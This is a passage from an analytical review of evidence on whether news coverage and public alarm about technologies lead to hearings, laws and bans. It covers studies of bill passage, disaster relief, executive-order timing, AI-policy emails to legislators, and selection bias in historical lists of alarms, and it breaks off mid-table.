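The worst mistake is in the data-breach example, where Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that people had sued Facebook under the act, although the bill never passed. These mistakes make the high scores poor evidence that news has predictive value, especially since moving a single year from one category to the other can change a score a good deal. The mistakes don't show that news has no predictive value.

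### Why coverage may slow a bill

Media attention might slow a law's passage even if it makes passage more likely. Wolfe (2012) measured the time between introduction and enactment for laws from the 109th Congress (2005–2006). After allowing for other factors, she found that bills with more media coverage took longer to pass. At high levels of coverage, this effect weakened over time.

Wolfe's explanation is that coverage brings new people and new ways of seeing the problem into the debate. A drone bill might start as a question of air safety, for example, and then attract groups concerned about privacy, policing and farming. Satisfying one group may upset another. An obscure bill can pass quickly because few people have a reason to object.

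The Niskanen Center's podcast *The Science of Politics* discussed two similar explanations in the episode *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*. John Lovett of Wake Forest University finds that coverage leads more rank-and-file members of Congress to intervene, which makes it harder for party leaders to pass a bill. Mary Layton Atkinson of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte finds that reporters focus on partisan conflict and procedure. Voters then come to see Congress as dysfunctional, and support for changing policy falls.

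These explanations are plausible, but controversy might also account for both the coverage and the delay, since controversial bills attract reporters and take longer to pass. Wolfe allowed for other factors, but controversy is hard to measure fully. She also studied how long successful bills took to become law, so the delay she found can't be used to estimate how many heavily covered bills fail.

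*Braking for Immigrants?* (Schuck, 2025), a master's thesis, covers 1,595 immigration bills introduced in Congress from 2009 to 2020, including those that failed. Of these, 24 (1.5%) became law. The thesis compares the bills' progress with the number of seconds that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC spent on immigration. Coverage of immigration in general had no significant effect on passage, but coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration" had a significant negative effect (hazard ratio 0.9987).

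A hazard ratio below 1 means that a bill is less likely to pass at any given time. Schuck calls the effect relatively weak because 0.9987 is close to 1, but this ratio is for one extra second of coverage. If every extra second has the same effect, an extra minute would multiply the rate of passage by 0.9987⁶⁰, or about 0.925, a reduction of 7.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that minute runs from a reduction of less than 1% to one of about 14%, so the effect could be substantial or negligible.

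The cause of this result is also uncertain. The model included 1,459 bills but only 20 that passed, so a few unusual laws could have had a large influence on the result. Democrats sponsored 21 of the 24 successful bills, yet the main model didn't control for the sponsor's party. Schuck also measured coverage over the whole period in which a bill was active, so bills that were active longer had more time to accumulate coverage. This could make coverage look like a cause of delay even if it had no effect. The bill with the most coverage in her data was also active the longest, at 675 days.

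In one case from the thesis, strong public alarm did not produce a statute. In 2018 the press reported that the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. Cable coverage of "family separation" rose from an average of less than 30 seconds in the preceding months to 16 minutes in June, and people protested across the country. The president signed an order intended to end the practice, but Schuck found that bills on the subject never got past the earliest stages and that Congress passed no immigration bills that year.

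News coverage may increase the number of hearings and also delay laws. A hearing lets politicians show that they take a problem seriously without agreeing on what to do about it. Coverage makes hearings more attractive, and competing committees may each want their own. But passing a law requires agreement, and the same coverage may draw in more people who disagree. Forecasters may therefore be wrong to treat a burst of hearings as a sign that a law is close.

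News coverage can also delay a bill after its introduction and still bring the law about sooner. Suppose coverage persuades a senator to introduce a bill a year earlier, but then adds six months to its passage. Wolfe's method would record a six-month delay because it measures from the bill's introduction, even though the law would pass six months sooner than it would have without the coverage. Measuring the whole lag from alarm to law also requires studying the time before a bill is introduced.

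### When the news reflects policy

The studies so far mostly treat news as preceding political action. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, tested whether news follows political action. They studied US spending on defense, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. They used software to find sentences about spending increases or decreases in articles from 17 major newspapers, then subtracted the number about decreases from the number about increases. They measured public opinion with a survey that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little.

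First they used each year's figures to predict the next year's. For spending, a simplified version of their equation is:

change in spending = a + b × public opinion last year + c × news last year + d × last year's change + error

Public opinion had a clear effect on spending. The effect of news was positive but just short of significance at the 10 percent level (p = 0.101). Public opinion also predicted news coverage in the following year, which suggests that newspapers were partly reflecting what people already wanted.

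Wlezien and Soroka then split each year's coverage in half, because Congress usually decides the next year's budget in the fall. Coverage from the first half of the fiscal year now predicted spending decisions, with an effect about as large as that of public opinion. Coverage from the second half partly reflected decisions made that year, although this result was only marginally significant. The apparent influence of news on spending disappeared when they used more recent coverage in the model. They concluded that the news mostly reflects policy and opinion, but accepted that it may also influence both.

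The yearly article counts that Sheshadri and colleagues used may mix early coverage with reports of the decision itself, which is another reason to treat them with caution. Monthly counts are less likely to do this, and a forecaster can avoid the problem by using only articles published before the forecast.

The effect of public opinion in this study is compatible with the null result for hearings because the two studies measured different things. Gallup asked people which problem was most important, while the spending survey measured what they wanted the government to do. People who think AI is the country's most important problem may want either stricter rules or more investment. Polls on support for a particular rule may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than polls that only measure how worried people are.

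Wlezien and Soroka also found that public demand for spending tended to fall after spending rose. If demand for regulation behaves the same way, a modest first law could reduce pressure for a stronger one. However, they did not study regulation, and Congress has to make a budget every year but can go decades without passing a law on a particular technology. Even in their better model, opinion, news and the previous year's change together explained only about 17% of the variation in spending changes.

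Researchers disagree about whether the press or politicians usually lead. Walgrave and colleagues wrote that the few studies to test both directions had found that the press had the larger effect. The review by van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, reports that some studies find a stronger influence from the press and others a much stronger one from politicians. He also notes that politicians may act because they expect coverage. If a minister drops a plan to avoid bad headlines before any article appears, a comparison of past news with later action would miss the influence of the press.

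### Drunk driving

The history of American drunk-driving policy suggests that a surge of coverage can have both quick and longer-term effects. Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, studied news and policy from 1978 to 1995, including 118 bills in Congress. Coverage rose quickly from 1981 to 1984 as activists drew attention to the problem, stayed high for the rest of the decade, and then declined.

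Yanovitzky expected politicians to hurry to adopt immediate measures, such as harsher penalties, while coverage was rising. Once coverage leveled off, they would feel less urgency, but agencies and committees would keep working on the problem as part of their routine. Politicians' attention would therefore fall when coverage fell, while the number of policy measures would keep growing more slowly. If so, a count of measures that stopped after two years would miss much of the effect of a surge in coverage.

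Yanovitzky's results support part of this account. Policymakers' actions followed the descriptions of the problem and the solutions that appeared in the news, and coverage had a visible effect mainly during periods of intensive policymaking. He also found that activists were no more influential than policymakers in setting the media's agenda, so some of the coverage that seemed to influence policymakers had come from policymakers themselves. Several of his tests used only 17 or 18 yearly observations, too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

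Drunk driving may also have been an unusually easy issue to legislate on. Most coverage presented it as a crime and held individual drivers responsible, and one legislator described the cause as "simply too popular to oppose". Yanovitzky argued that policy should change faster when coverage is one-sided than when there is debate and criticism. This could explain why alarm seems to have helped drunk-driving laws, while coverage of illegal immigration was associated with fewer successful bills. A new technology with many satisfied users and a wealthy industry behind it will probably be more like immigration, unless the alarm is about a narrow use that almost nobody defends.

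### Effects, lags and limits

| Study | Outcome | Lag | Effect of news | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walgrave and colleagues | A topic's share of congressional hearings | Coverage averaged over the previous three months | 0.436 points per point of coverage, or 0.26 without a storm plus 0.13 for each storm month | Explains about 5% of variation within topics, and does not cover laws |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, *The Causal Link* | Federal laws | Not stated | A prenatal period came before about 42% of laws | A hit rate with no predictive value, and some coverage came after the law |
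| Sheshadri and colleagues, *Framing Matters* | Years in which Congress or a state debated, passed or amended laws | Yearly figures, with coverage and law sometimes in the same year | A score of 0.875 for drones | Eight labels, wrong dates for some laws, and a draft |
| Wolfe | Time from a bill's introduction to its becoming law | Varies by bill | More coverage went with slower passage | One Congress, and controversy may explain both |
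| Schuck | Passage of immigration bills | Coverage while the bill was active | None for general coverage, and about 7.5% slower for each minute on "illegal immigration" | Only 20 successful bills in the model |
| Wlezien and Soroka | Yearly changes in federal spending | From about six months to a year | Positive, but it depends on how the model is set up | Covers budgets, which Congress must pass every year |
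| Yanovitzky | Attention and action on drunk driving | Months to years | Policy followed the news, mainly in periods of intensive policymaking | One popular cause, with few yearly observations |

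## Experiments on newsrooms and legislators

Statistical studies can't fully separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events covered, such as the Exxon Valdez spill. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which people see a story or when a newspaper prints it, so the groups or weeks they compare should differ only by chance and by the coverage. When researchers can't randomize the news, they sometimes look for something close to chance, such as an unrelated event that pushes a story off the air.

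### Small outlets and public discussion

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded American news outlets to schedule certain stories by coin flip. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the final experiments. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject within that area and each wrote roughly one article. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the topic, and flipped a coin to determine which week the articles would run. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

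On average, the outlets published about three extra articles in the chosen week. Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect fell close to zero by the sixth. Over the week, Americans wrote about 13,166 extra posts, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position.

The study's best-known figure, a 62.7% increase, is the number of extra posts over a whole week as a percentage of the usual number for a single day. As a percentage of the usual number for a week, the increase was 10.4%. The Harvard Gazette reported that discussion "rose by more than 62 percent", which a reader could easily take for the weekly increase. The true effect is also quite uncertain. Because each experiment was expensive, King and colleagues kept adding experiments only until the result was statistically significant. They say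 a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate.

Even so, this is good evidence that a few small outlets can get more people talking about an issue when nothing new has happened. Larger outlets may have a larger effect. King and colleagues looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water and saw discussion of water quality rise by more than 300% for a day, but they chose that example themselves. Their experiment did not measure hearings, bills or laws, and the discussion faded well before a committee could normally have arranged a hearing. Sheshadri and colleagues called their study of news and legislation similar in spirit to the experiment, but they did not randomize anything, so their study does not show that the effect on Twitter discussion extends to laws.

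More discussion doesn't necessarily mean that people want different policies. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Readers saw a copy of the site with either a true story or an invented one that reversed the facts. When the site's news section reported that crime had fallen, 68.5% of readers later answered correctly that it had, compared with 35.2% when it reported that crime had risen. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe readers felt, or on whether they wanted to allow facial recognition in public places. The other three experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, gave similar results.

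These readers saw one story for a short time, and months of frightening headlines might have a larger effect. But if alarm affects officials within weeks, it may be mainly because they notice the coverage and discussion, rather than because voters have changed their minds. That would fit Walgrave and colleagues' finding that news, but not public concern in polls, predicted congressional hearings.

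### Disasters and the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the US government. The networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which released American aid.

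Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a general pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. They needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster but had no connection with how bad it was. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that the evening news spent on its top three stories. When those stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the networks were about 4 percentage points less likely to cover a disaster, and the government was about 3 points less likely to send relief. If busy news affects relief only by crowding out coverage of the disaster, a simple division gives the effect of coverage:

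effect of coverage on relief = effect of busy news on relief ÷ effect of busy news on coverage

These figures give 3 ÷ 4, so coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The same calculation using only the Olympics gives about 110 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise the method is. Eisensee and Strömberg's preferred estimate, which uses both, is 68 points with a standard error of 25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 points to more than 100.

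This large effect applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet day and skip on a busy one. An enormous earthquake gets both coverage and relief whatever else is happening, and a small landslide usually gets neither. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg thought the average effect of coverage was unlikely to exceed 16 points. If regulation works similarly, news coverage will matter most when officials are nearly undecided, and an average over all alarms will hide this.

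The calculation fails if busy news also distracts officials. Some Olympics caused political disputes, such as the boycotted Games of 1980 and 1984, so Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the four most political Summer Games. The link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also left out the third of each year's disasters that happened when the news was busiest, and got a similar but much less precise estimate of the effect of coverage. Distraction among officials is therefore probably not the main explanation.

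Sending relief is a much easier decision than regulating an industry. An ambassador could declare a disaster without a vote, and until 2002 could initially commit at most $25,000. Few people have a reason to lobby against help for flood victims. Eisensee and Strömberg also thought the press might have more influence over foreign policy than domestic policy, because voters have less first-hand knowledge of foreign affairs.

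The study also found that coverage depends heavily on the kind of harm. A food shortage had to kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, found a similar bias in 135 million articles published since 2016, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires getting more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. A technology that causes a sudden crash is therefore likely to produce more media alarm than one that does greater damage slowly.

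### When officials choose the day

Unlike earthquakes, most official decisions happen on dates that officials choose. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2019) studied 1,647 executive orders from 1979 to 2016. American presidents use these orders to direct the government without a vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante measured news pressure much as Eisensee and Strömberg did, but left out stories about the orders themselves.

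When the opposing party controlled at least one house of Congress, presidents were more likely to sign orders just before a busy news day. Five extra minutes of news pressure the next day was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of an order, which was usually about 10%. The pattern came mainly from orders on topics the president and Congress had recently disagreed about, and it did not appear when the president's party controlled both houses.

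Executive orders coincided with busy coverage of predictable events such as campaigns and sports, which a president can plan around, but not with coverage of earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings. Presidents also had a reason to care about the day after an order in particular, because second-day coverage was more critical and more often included reactions from Congress. This evidence is not experimental, and presidents may have created some of the distractions themselves, since orders also coincided with predictable news about the president. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without some deliberate timing.

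Strategic timing causes trouble for any model that treats coverage as an outside force acting on officials. The simplest such model is:

decisions this week = a + b × coverage of the topic this week + error

The coefficient b measures the effect of coverage only if coverage is unrelated to everything in the error term, including officials' plans. Suppose an official will sign ten unpopular orders this year whatever the newspapers print, and saves them for weeks when an election or a World Cup fills the news. Coverage of the topic will be low in those weeks, so b will be negative, and a researcher may conclude that coverage prevents orders when it changed only their dates. An official who wants credit for a popular rule may instead announce it while reporters are writing about the subject. Then b will be positive even if the rule would have been issued anyway.

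Using last month's coverage instead of this week's helps, but an official can still wait for a surge in coverage before announcing something. The Olympics are also a risky choice for studying the timing of regulation because officials know the dates years ahead, so unexpected events would be better. Forecasters have less to worry about, since signing a rule a few days earlier or later rarely changes whether it arrives within a year.

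Attention may also affect what politicians decide. Djourelova and Durante cite other research which found that members of the US House vote more often with special interests and less often with their constituents when nonpolitical events dominate the news. An industry may therefore find it easier to defeat a rule once the alarm has faded, even if public opinion about the rule hasn't changed.

### Emails about AI

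Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the most direct experiment on legislators and a new technology, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the organization. Each email also emphasized either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for legislators in December 2021, according to their article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

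The researchers measured engagement by clicks on links to further material, and by registration for and attendance at the webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 of 100 offices responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14 responses. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information, and they found no difference between the emails about ethics and the emails about competition. Legislatures with more professional resources responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

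The theory of availability cascades implies that vivid stories should influence legislators more than expert estimates do, and this experiment gives that idea little support. But it wasn't quite a test of alarm. Schiff and Schiff mention one story about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and another about competition between the United States and China. A legislator worried about China may want to promote AI rather than restrict it. The emails also came from a single organization, while a real surge of alarm reaches legislators from many sources at once.

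The outcome was minor, too, since clicking a link takes a few seconds and an aide may have done it. Legislators may also respond differently now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan and examines how partisan conflict can enter a new issue. A story that interested both parties in 2021 might interest only one once they have taken sides.

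Other evidence on legislators comes from how closely newspapers' readership matches congressional districts. A paper has more reason to cover a representative when most of its readers live in that representative's district than when they are spread across ten. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg used changes in this match when states redrew their districts. Where the match was poor, representatives got less coverage and voters were less likely to remember their names. These representatives also testified at fewer congressional hearings, and their districts received less federal money. This is fairly strong evidence that the press affects what legislators do, but it concerns years of routine coverage of a politician, not a sudden surge of concern about a technology.

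### Reporters who work with officials

In the 1980s David Protess, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues at Northwestern University studied the effects of investigative journalism. Reporters told them about stories in advance, so the researchers could interview the public and officials before and after a story appeared. *Media and Agenda Setting* (1983) examined an NBC television report on fraud in home health care. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch either the report or a different program. Those who saw the report came to think the problem was more important. So did government policymakers, though the researchers could not assign them at random.

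Senate hearings on the fraud followed. The reporters and the staff of a Senate subcommittee had been working together before the broadcast, and the researchers concluded that this collaboration, rather than the change in public opinion, had led to the official response. In *Uncovering Rape* (1985), the group studied a Chicago newspaper's series on sexual assault and found little change in the views of the public or of officials. The clearest change was in the newspaper's own coverage of the subject.

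These case studies were few, and other events could have influenced the officials between interviews, but they show how simply counting alarms and hearings can mislead. If, before a report airs, a committee has already agreed to hold a hearing, the hearing may follow the broadcast by only days even though the public's reaction did nothing to cause it. A strict count would exclude that hearing. A forecaster can still learn something from such a report, especially if it quotes committee staff who are preparing to investigate.

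### Where the causal evidence runs out

The table shows the closest causal evidence for each level of the outcome ladder. None of the researchers in the table randomized coverage of a technology and then recorded whether governments regulated it.

| Level | Closest causal evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing or inquiry | Emails got legislators' attention, and representatives with more local coverage testified more often | A test of whether a surge of coverage causes a hearing |
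| Non-binding guidelines | None of these studies | Any direct test |
| Binding agency rule | Coverage led officials to use existing powers to send disaster relief | A decision that an industry opposes and that requires a long procedure |
| Statute | Members of the House vote differently when the media are distracted | Evidence that coverage changes whether a law passes |
| Ban or moratorium | None of these studies | Any direct test |

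Djourelova and Durante's research on executive orders doesn't fill the gap in evidence on agency rules, because they studied when presidents signed orders, not whether coverage made orders more likely.

An experiment on whether news coverage helps bills become law would be very hard to run because so few bills pass. Of the immigration bills in Schuck's thesis, only 1.5% became law. If extra coverage doubled that to 3%, a researcher would need about 1,500 bills with extra coverage and another 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Congress took twelve years to produce the 1,595 bills in the thesis, and many of those would have competed for the same news coverage.

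## Lists of past technology alarms and what followed them

A good list of past alarms could show how often regulation follows an alarm, which these experiments don't. If the compiler chose the alarms without regard to what followed, their predictive value is the share that governments answered with a given kind of regulation. Very few lists meet that condition. People remember an alarm better if it led to a famous law, and many compilers want to show that governments act too late or too readily.

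### Lawless's case studies

Edward Lawless came closest to making such a list in his 1977 book *Technology and Social Shock*. His team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. They left out routine transportation accidents and industrial fires, workplace dangers such as mine disasters, and matters of government security. The one security case they included was the death of sheep near the US Army's Dugway testing ground in Utah.

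The original list of 200 included episodes that alarmed people, whether or not a government acted, so it is a much better starting point than a list of famous laws. The 45 cases chosen from it are a less reliable sample, because although Lawless meant them to be representative, his team didn't closely follow any specific criteria. The team may have preferred eventful cases, which would tend to involve hearings, lawsuits and new rules. On the other hand, leaving out workplace dangers removed an area in which governments have issued many binding rules.

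Lawless wrote up his cases as histories, and the later studies that reuse them don't report how many led to a binding rule. A researcher could estimate the share by reading the histories and recording the highest level of the outcome ladder that each case reached, but 45 cases would give only a rough answer. If 9 of them (20%) had led to a binding rule, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 34%. With all 200 episodes and the same share, it would run from about 15% to 26%.

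The cases are also old. The United States had no Environmental Protection Agency until 1970, so the chance that a federal rule followed an alarm in 1955 may be a poor guide to the chance that one would follow an alarm today.

### Whether the warnings were true

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 of Lawless's cases, dating from 1948 to 1971, to see which warnings had been right. He judged 18 to be valid warnings of real health threats and 13 not to be, according to a review in *Resources* of his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

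Mazur then looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. The best sign was the warning's source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of coverage made no difference, and neither did efforts by journalists or their sources to get more of it.

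The pattern had important exceptions. Mazur pointed out that Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist and a citizen, and that her readers remembered other recent scares. Because there were only 31 cases, judging a few differently could also change the pattern. For example, Mazur counted a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, but according to a later review for the European Environment Agency, the evidence was unsettled.

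Mazur tested whether warnings were true, not whether governments acted on them. The totals of 18 true warnings and 13 false ones therefore don't show whether regulators could tell the two apart. If regulators had acted on 12 of the true warnings and 4 of the false ones, they would have been fairly good at it, but if they had acted on 12 of the true warnings and 9 of the false ones, they would have done no better than guessing.

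The summary of Mazur's research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes policymakers as frustrated by their inability to distinguish real hazards from false alarms. Walgrave and colleagues found that more coverage leads to more hearings. If false alarms get as much coverage as true ones, as Mazur's finding suggests, they should also get about as many hearings. False alarms may be less likely to lead to binding rules, because an agency usually has to defend its evidence before it can impose one.

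### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency (EEA), a European Union body, wanted to know why governments had been so slow to act on real hazards. For the first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts dated the early warnings about each hazard and traced what people did with the information. A second volume in 2013 added some long-known hazards, including lead in gasoline, according to the EEA's *Introduction*.

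Asbestos shows how long the delays could be. According to the EEA's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the second volume, doctors identified the lung disease asbestosis between 1906 and 1929. They linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and have known since 1960 that it also causes mesothelioma, another cancer. Britain introduced binding rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931 and banned the last types of asbestos in 1999. The rules came 25 years after 1906, and the full ban came 93 years after 1906 and 39 years after 1960.

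Regulating leaded gasoline took nearly as long. In 1925, after several workers making the lead additive had died, scientists warned at a conference called by the US Surgeon General that the fuel could poison the public. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules to reduce lead in gasoline 48 years later, in 1973. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after the warning.

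The EEA offers several explanations for such delays. Companies that have invested heavily in a technology want to earn their money back before they change it. Lead, asbestos and a few other products also dominated their markets. Their low prices did not include the cost of the harm, which discouraged anyone from developing substitutes. By the time researchers confirm that a technology is harmful, it has often changed, so people assume that the current version is safe. The first two reasons are close to Collingridge's argument that control becomes harder as a technology spreads.

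These figures aren't reliable estimates of the typical lag from alarm to regulation. They count from the first warning, which may come from a single scientist long before concern rises measurably among experts or in the press. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, another chapter of the second volume, date the first credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897, when there was no surge of alarm. The EEA also picked hazards on which governments had been slow to act, so its list can help explain delay but can't show how common it is. In all the case studies in the first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

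### Regulations that critics called unnecessary

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of government precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites for such cases and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that someone had called regulatory false positives, meaning rules against dangers that didn't exist.

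They accepted a case only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. A decision to do more research did not count as regulation. This is how they classified the 88 cases:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
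| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| A true regulatory false positive | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare. They counted four in 88 cases, or less than 5%, but 32 of the cases are still unsettled, so the true figure is uncertain. If governments had regulated all 32 and all turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false positives, or 41%, though that is very unlikely.

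Only two of the four false positives fit on the outcome ladder, because the other two led to no restrictions. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in people. American regulators also withdrew permission to sell irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and for years approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. In one of the other two cases, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to cause another disastrous harvest.

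The fourth false positive was the American response to swine flu in 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. By late March, President Ford had asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the program in December after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease. Governments can evidently act within months when experts agree and few people object. But drug companies may have welcomed an order for 200 million doses, and few industries would accept a restriction as readily.

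There is also some evidence that regulators can resist a false alarm. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated, but health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link.

Governments did not necessarily regulate the 77 cases outside the unregulated group of 11. Hansen and Tickner based most of the other categories on the evidence about a case's risks, regardless of what governments had done. For instance, they put American nuclear power in the group where critics had considered only some of the risks, but noted that it could also count as unregulated because the halt in construction was never official.

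Eight of the 88 cases came from Mazur or Lawless. Two of the eight were unregulated, and two were in a category that included only cases where officials had acted. Officials may or may not have acted in the other four, so the share with some official action is between 25% and 75%. The eight are also a biased sample of Lawless's cases, because critics had described them as overreactions.

### Quick responses and missing ones

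AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs covers events that activists used to argue for controls on a technology or industry. Several of them led to action much sooner than the hazards in *Late Lessons* did. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although the last ones ran until 2023. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, the chemicals responsible.

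In other cases little changed. AI Impacts found mixed evidence on whether extreme weather makes people more concerned about climate change, and the evidence that it affects policy was even less clear. After the cancer-cell scandal of 1964, more hospitals set up committees to review research, but no new statute followed directly.

The amount of harm does not explain the difference. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the suspicion of a laboratory leak had led to little change in regulation by December 2023. The oil spill seriously damaged one part of Alaska and led to a change in the law in about 17 months. The spill's clear cause and obvious remedy, stronger hulls, may have mattered more than the amount of harm, while people still disagree about where the virus came from. A known cause and an obvious remedy would both help open a policy window in Kingdon's sense.

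The dates in these lists also need checking. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention of 1985, which the Montreal Protocol built on, as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole. But governments adopted the convention in March 1985, before scientists published the discovery in May. A strict count would list only the Montreal Protocol as a result of the discovery.

The other entry is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American utilities began no new nuclear plants for decades afterward, but Hansen and Tickner show that they had started to pull back years earlier. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 plants by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and canceled nine. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 reactors. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. Much of the halt was therefore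 a business decision that the alarm did not cause, rather than a regulation.

The entry on COVID-19 is out of date because in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research that makes viruses more harmful, at least until a new policy was ready. A final "no" recorded in 2023 would have been wrong, but so would a forecast of action within three years of the pandemic.

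### How selection changes the share

By my count, eight of the twelve entries on the original list (67%) led to a binding rule, statute, ban or treaty somewhere.

Some outcomes appear more than once in the list. The scandals in Alabama and at Willowbrook led to the same law. The list also links both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep to Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops, although AI Impacts rates both events as having little relevance to that technology. Counting each outcome once gives six out of ten.

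Either share would support the expectation that regulation follows alarm, but a much lower true rate could produce it. Suppose there have been 100 alarms, and governments regulated after 20 of them. Someone compiling a list remembers 16 of those 20, because the laws are still in force and people still write about them. Of the 80 alarms that led to nothing, the compiler remembers only 8. The list then has 24 entries, and 16 of them (67%) led to regulation, compared with 20% of all 100 alarms.

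The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of regulated alarms divided by the number of unregulated ones:

odds on the list = true odds × (chance of listing a regulated alarm ÷ chance of listing an unregulated one)

In the example, the true odds of regulation are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. The compiler lists 80% of the regulated alarms and 10% of the unregulated ones, so a regulated alarm is eight times as likely to appear. The odds on the list are therefore 0.25 × 8 = 2, or two regulated alarms for every unregulated one.

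*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished study of environmental alarms, found an even higher share. Governments acted in 23 of its 26 cases, or 88%. Green chose the 26 from 71 suggestions drawn from experts and earlier writing. Each alarm had to involve forecasts of a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and a call for strong action. The share for all 71 could range from 32%, if governments acted in none of the 45 cases Green left out, to 96%, if they acted in all of them.

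Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, used the 26 cases to argue that global warming is another false alarm. They reject the mainstream evidence on climate change, and they judged that all 26 alarms had been wrong. Their classifications are hard to trust. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had studied radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, criticized an earlier version of the work in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). He pointed out that they recorded government intervention on radon, when the main federal policy was to recommend that people test their homes, which is non-binding guidance on the outcome ladder. Hansen and Tickner also classed radon as a real risk.

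The next table shows what the true share of alarms followed by regulation would be, depending on how much a list overrepresents them. Nobody knows which row is right for either list.

| How many times as likely a regulated alarm is to be listed | True share if the list shows 67% | True share if the list shows 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 8 | 20% | 49% |
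| 30 | 6% | 20% |

Selection can also push the share down. A list of hazards that governments ignored will suggest that warnings never work, and so will a list of tech panics that faded without a law. The lists in this section differ a good deal in how cases got onto them:

| List | How cases were chosen | Likely error in the share regulated |
|---|---|---|
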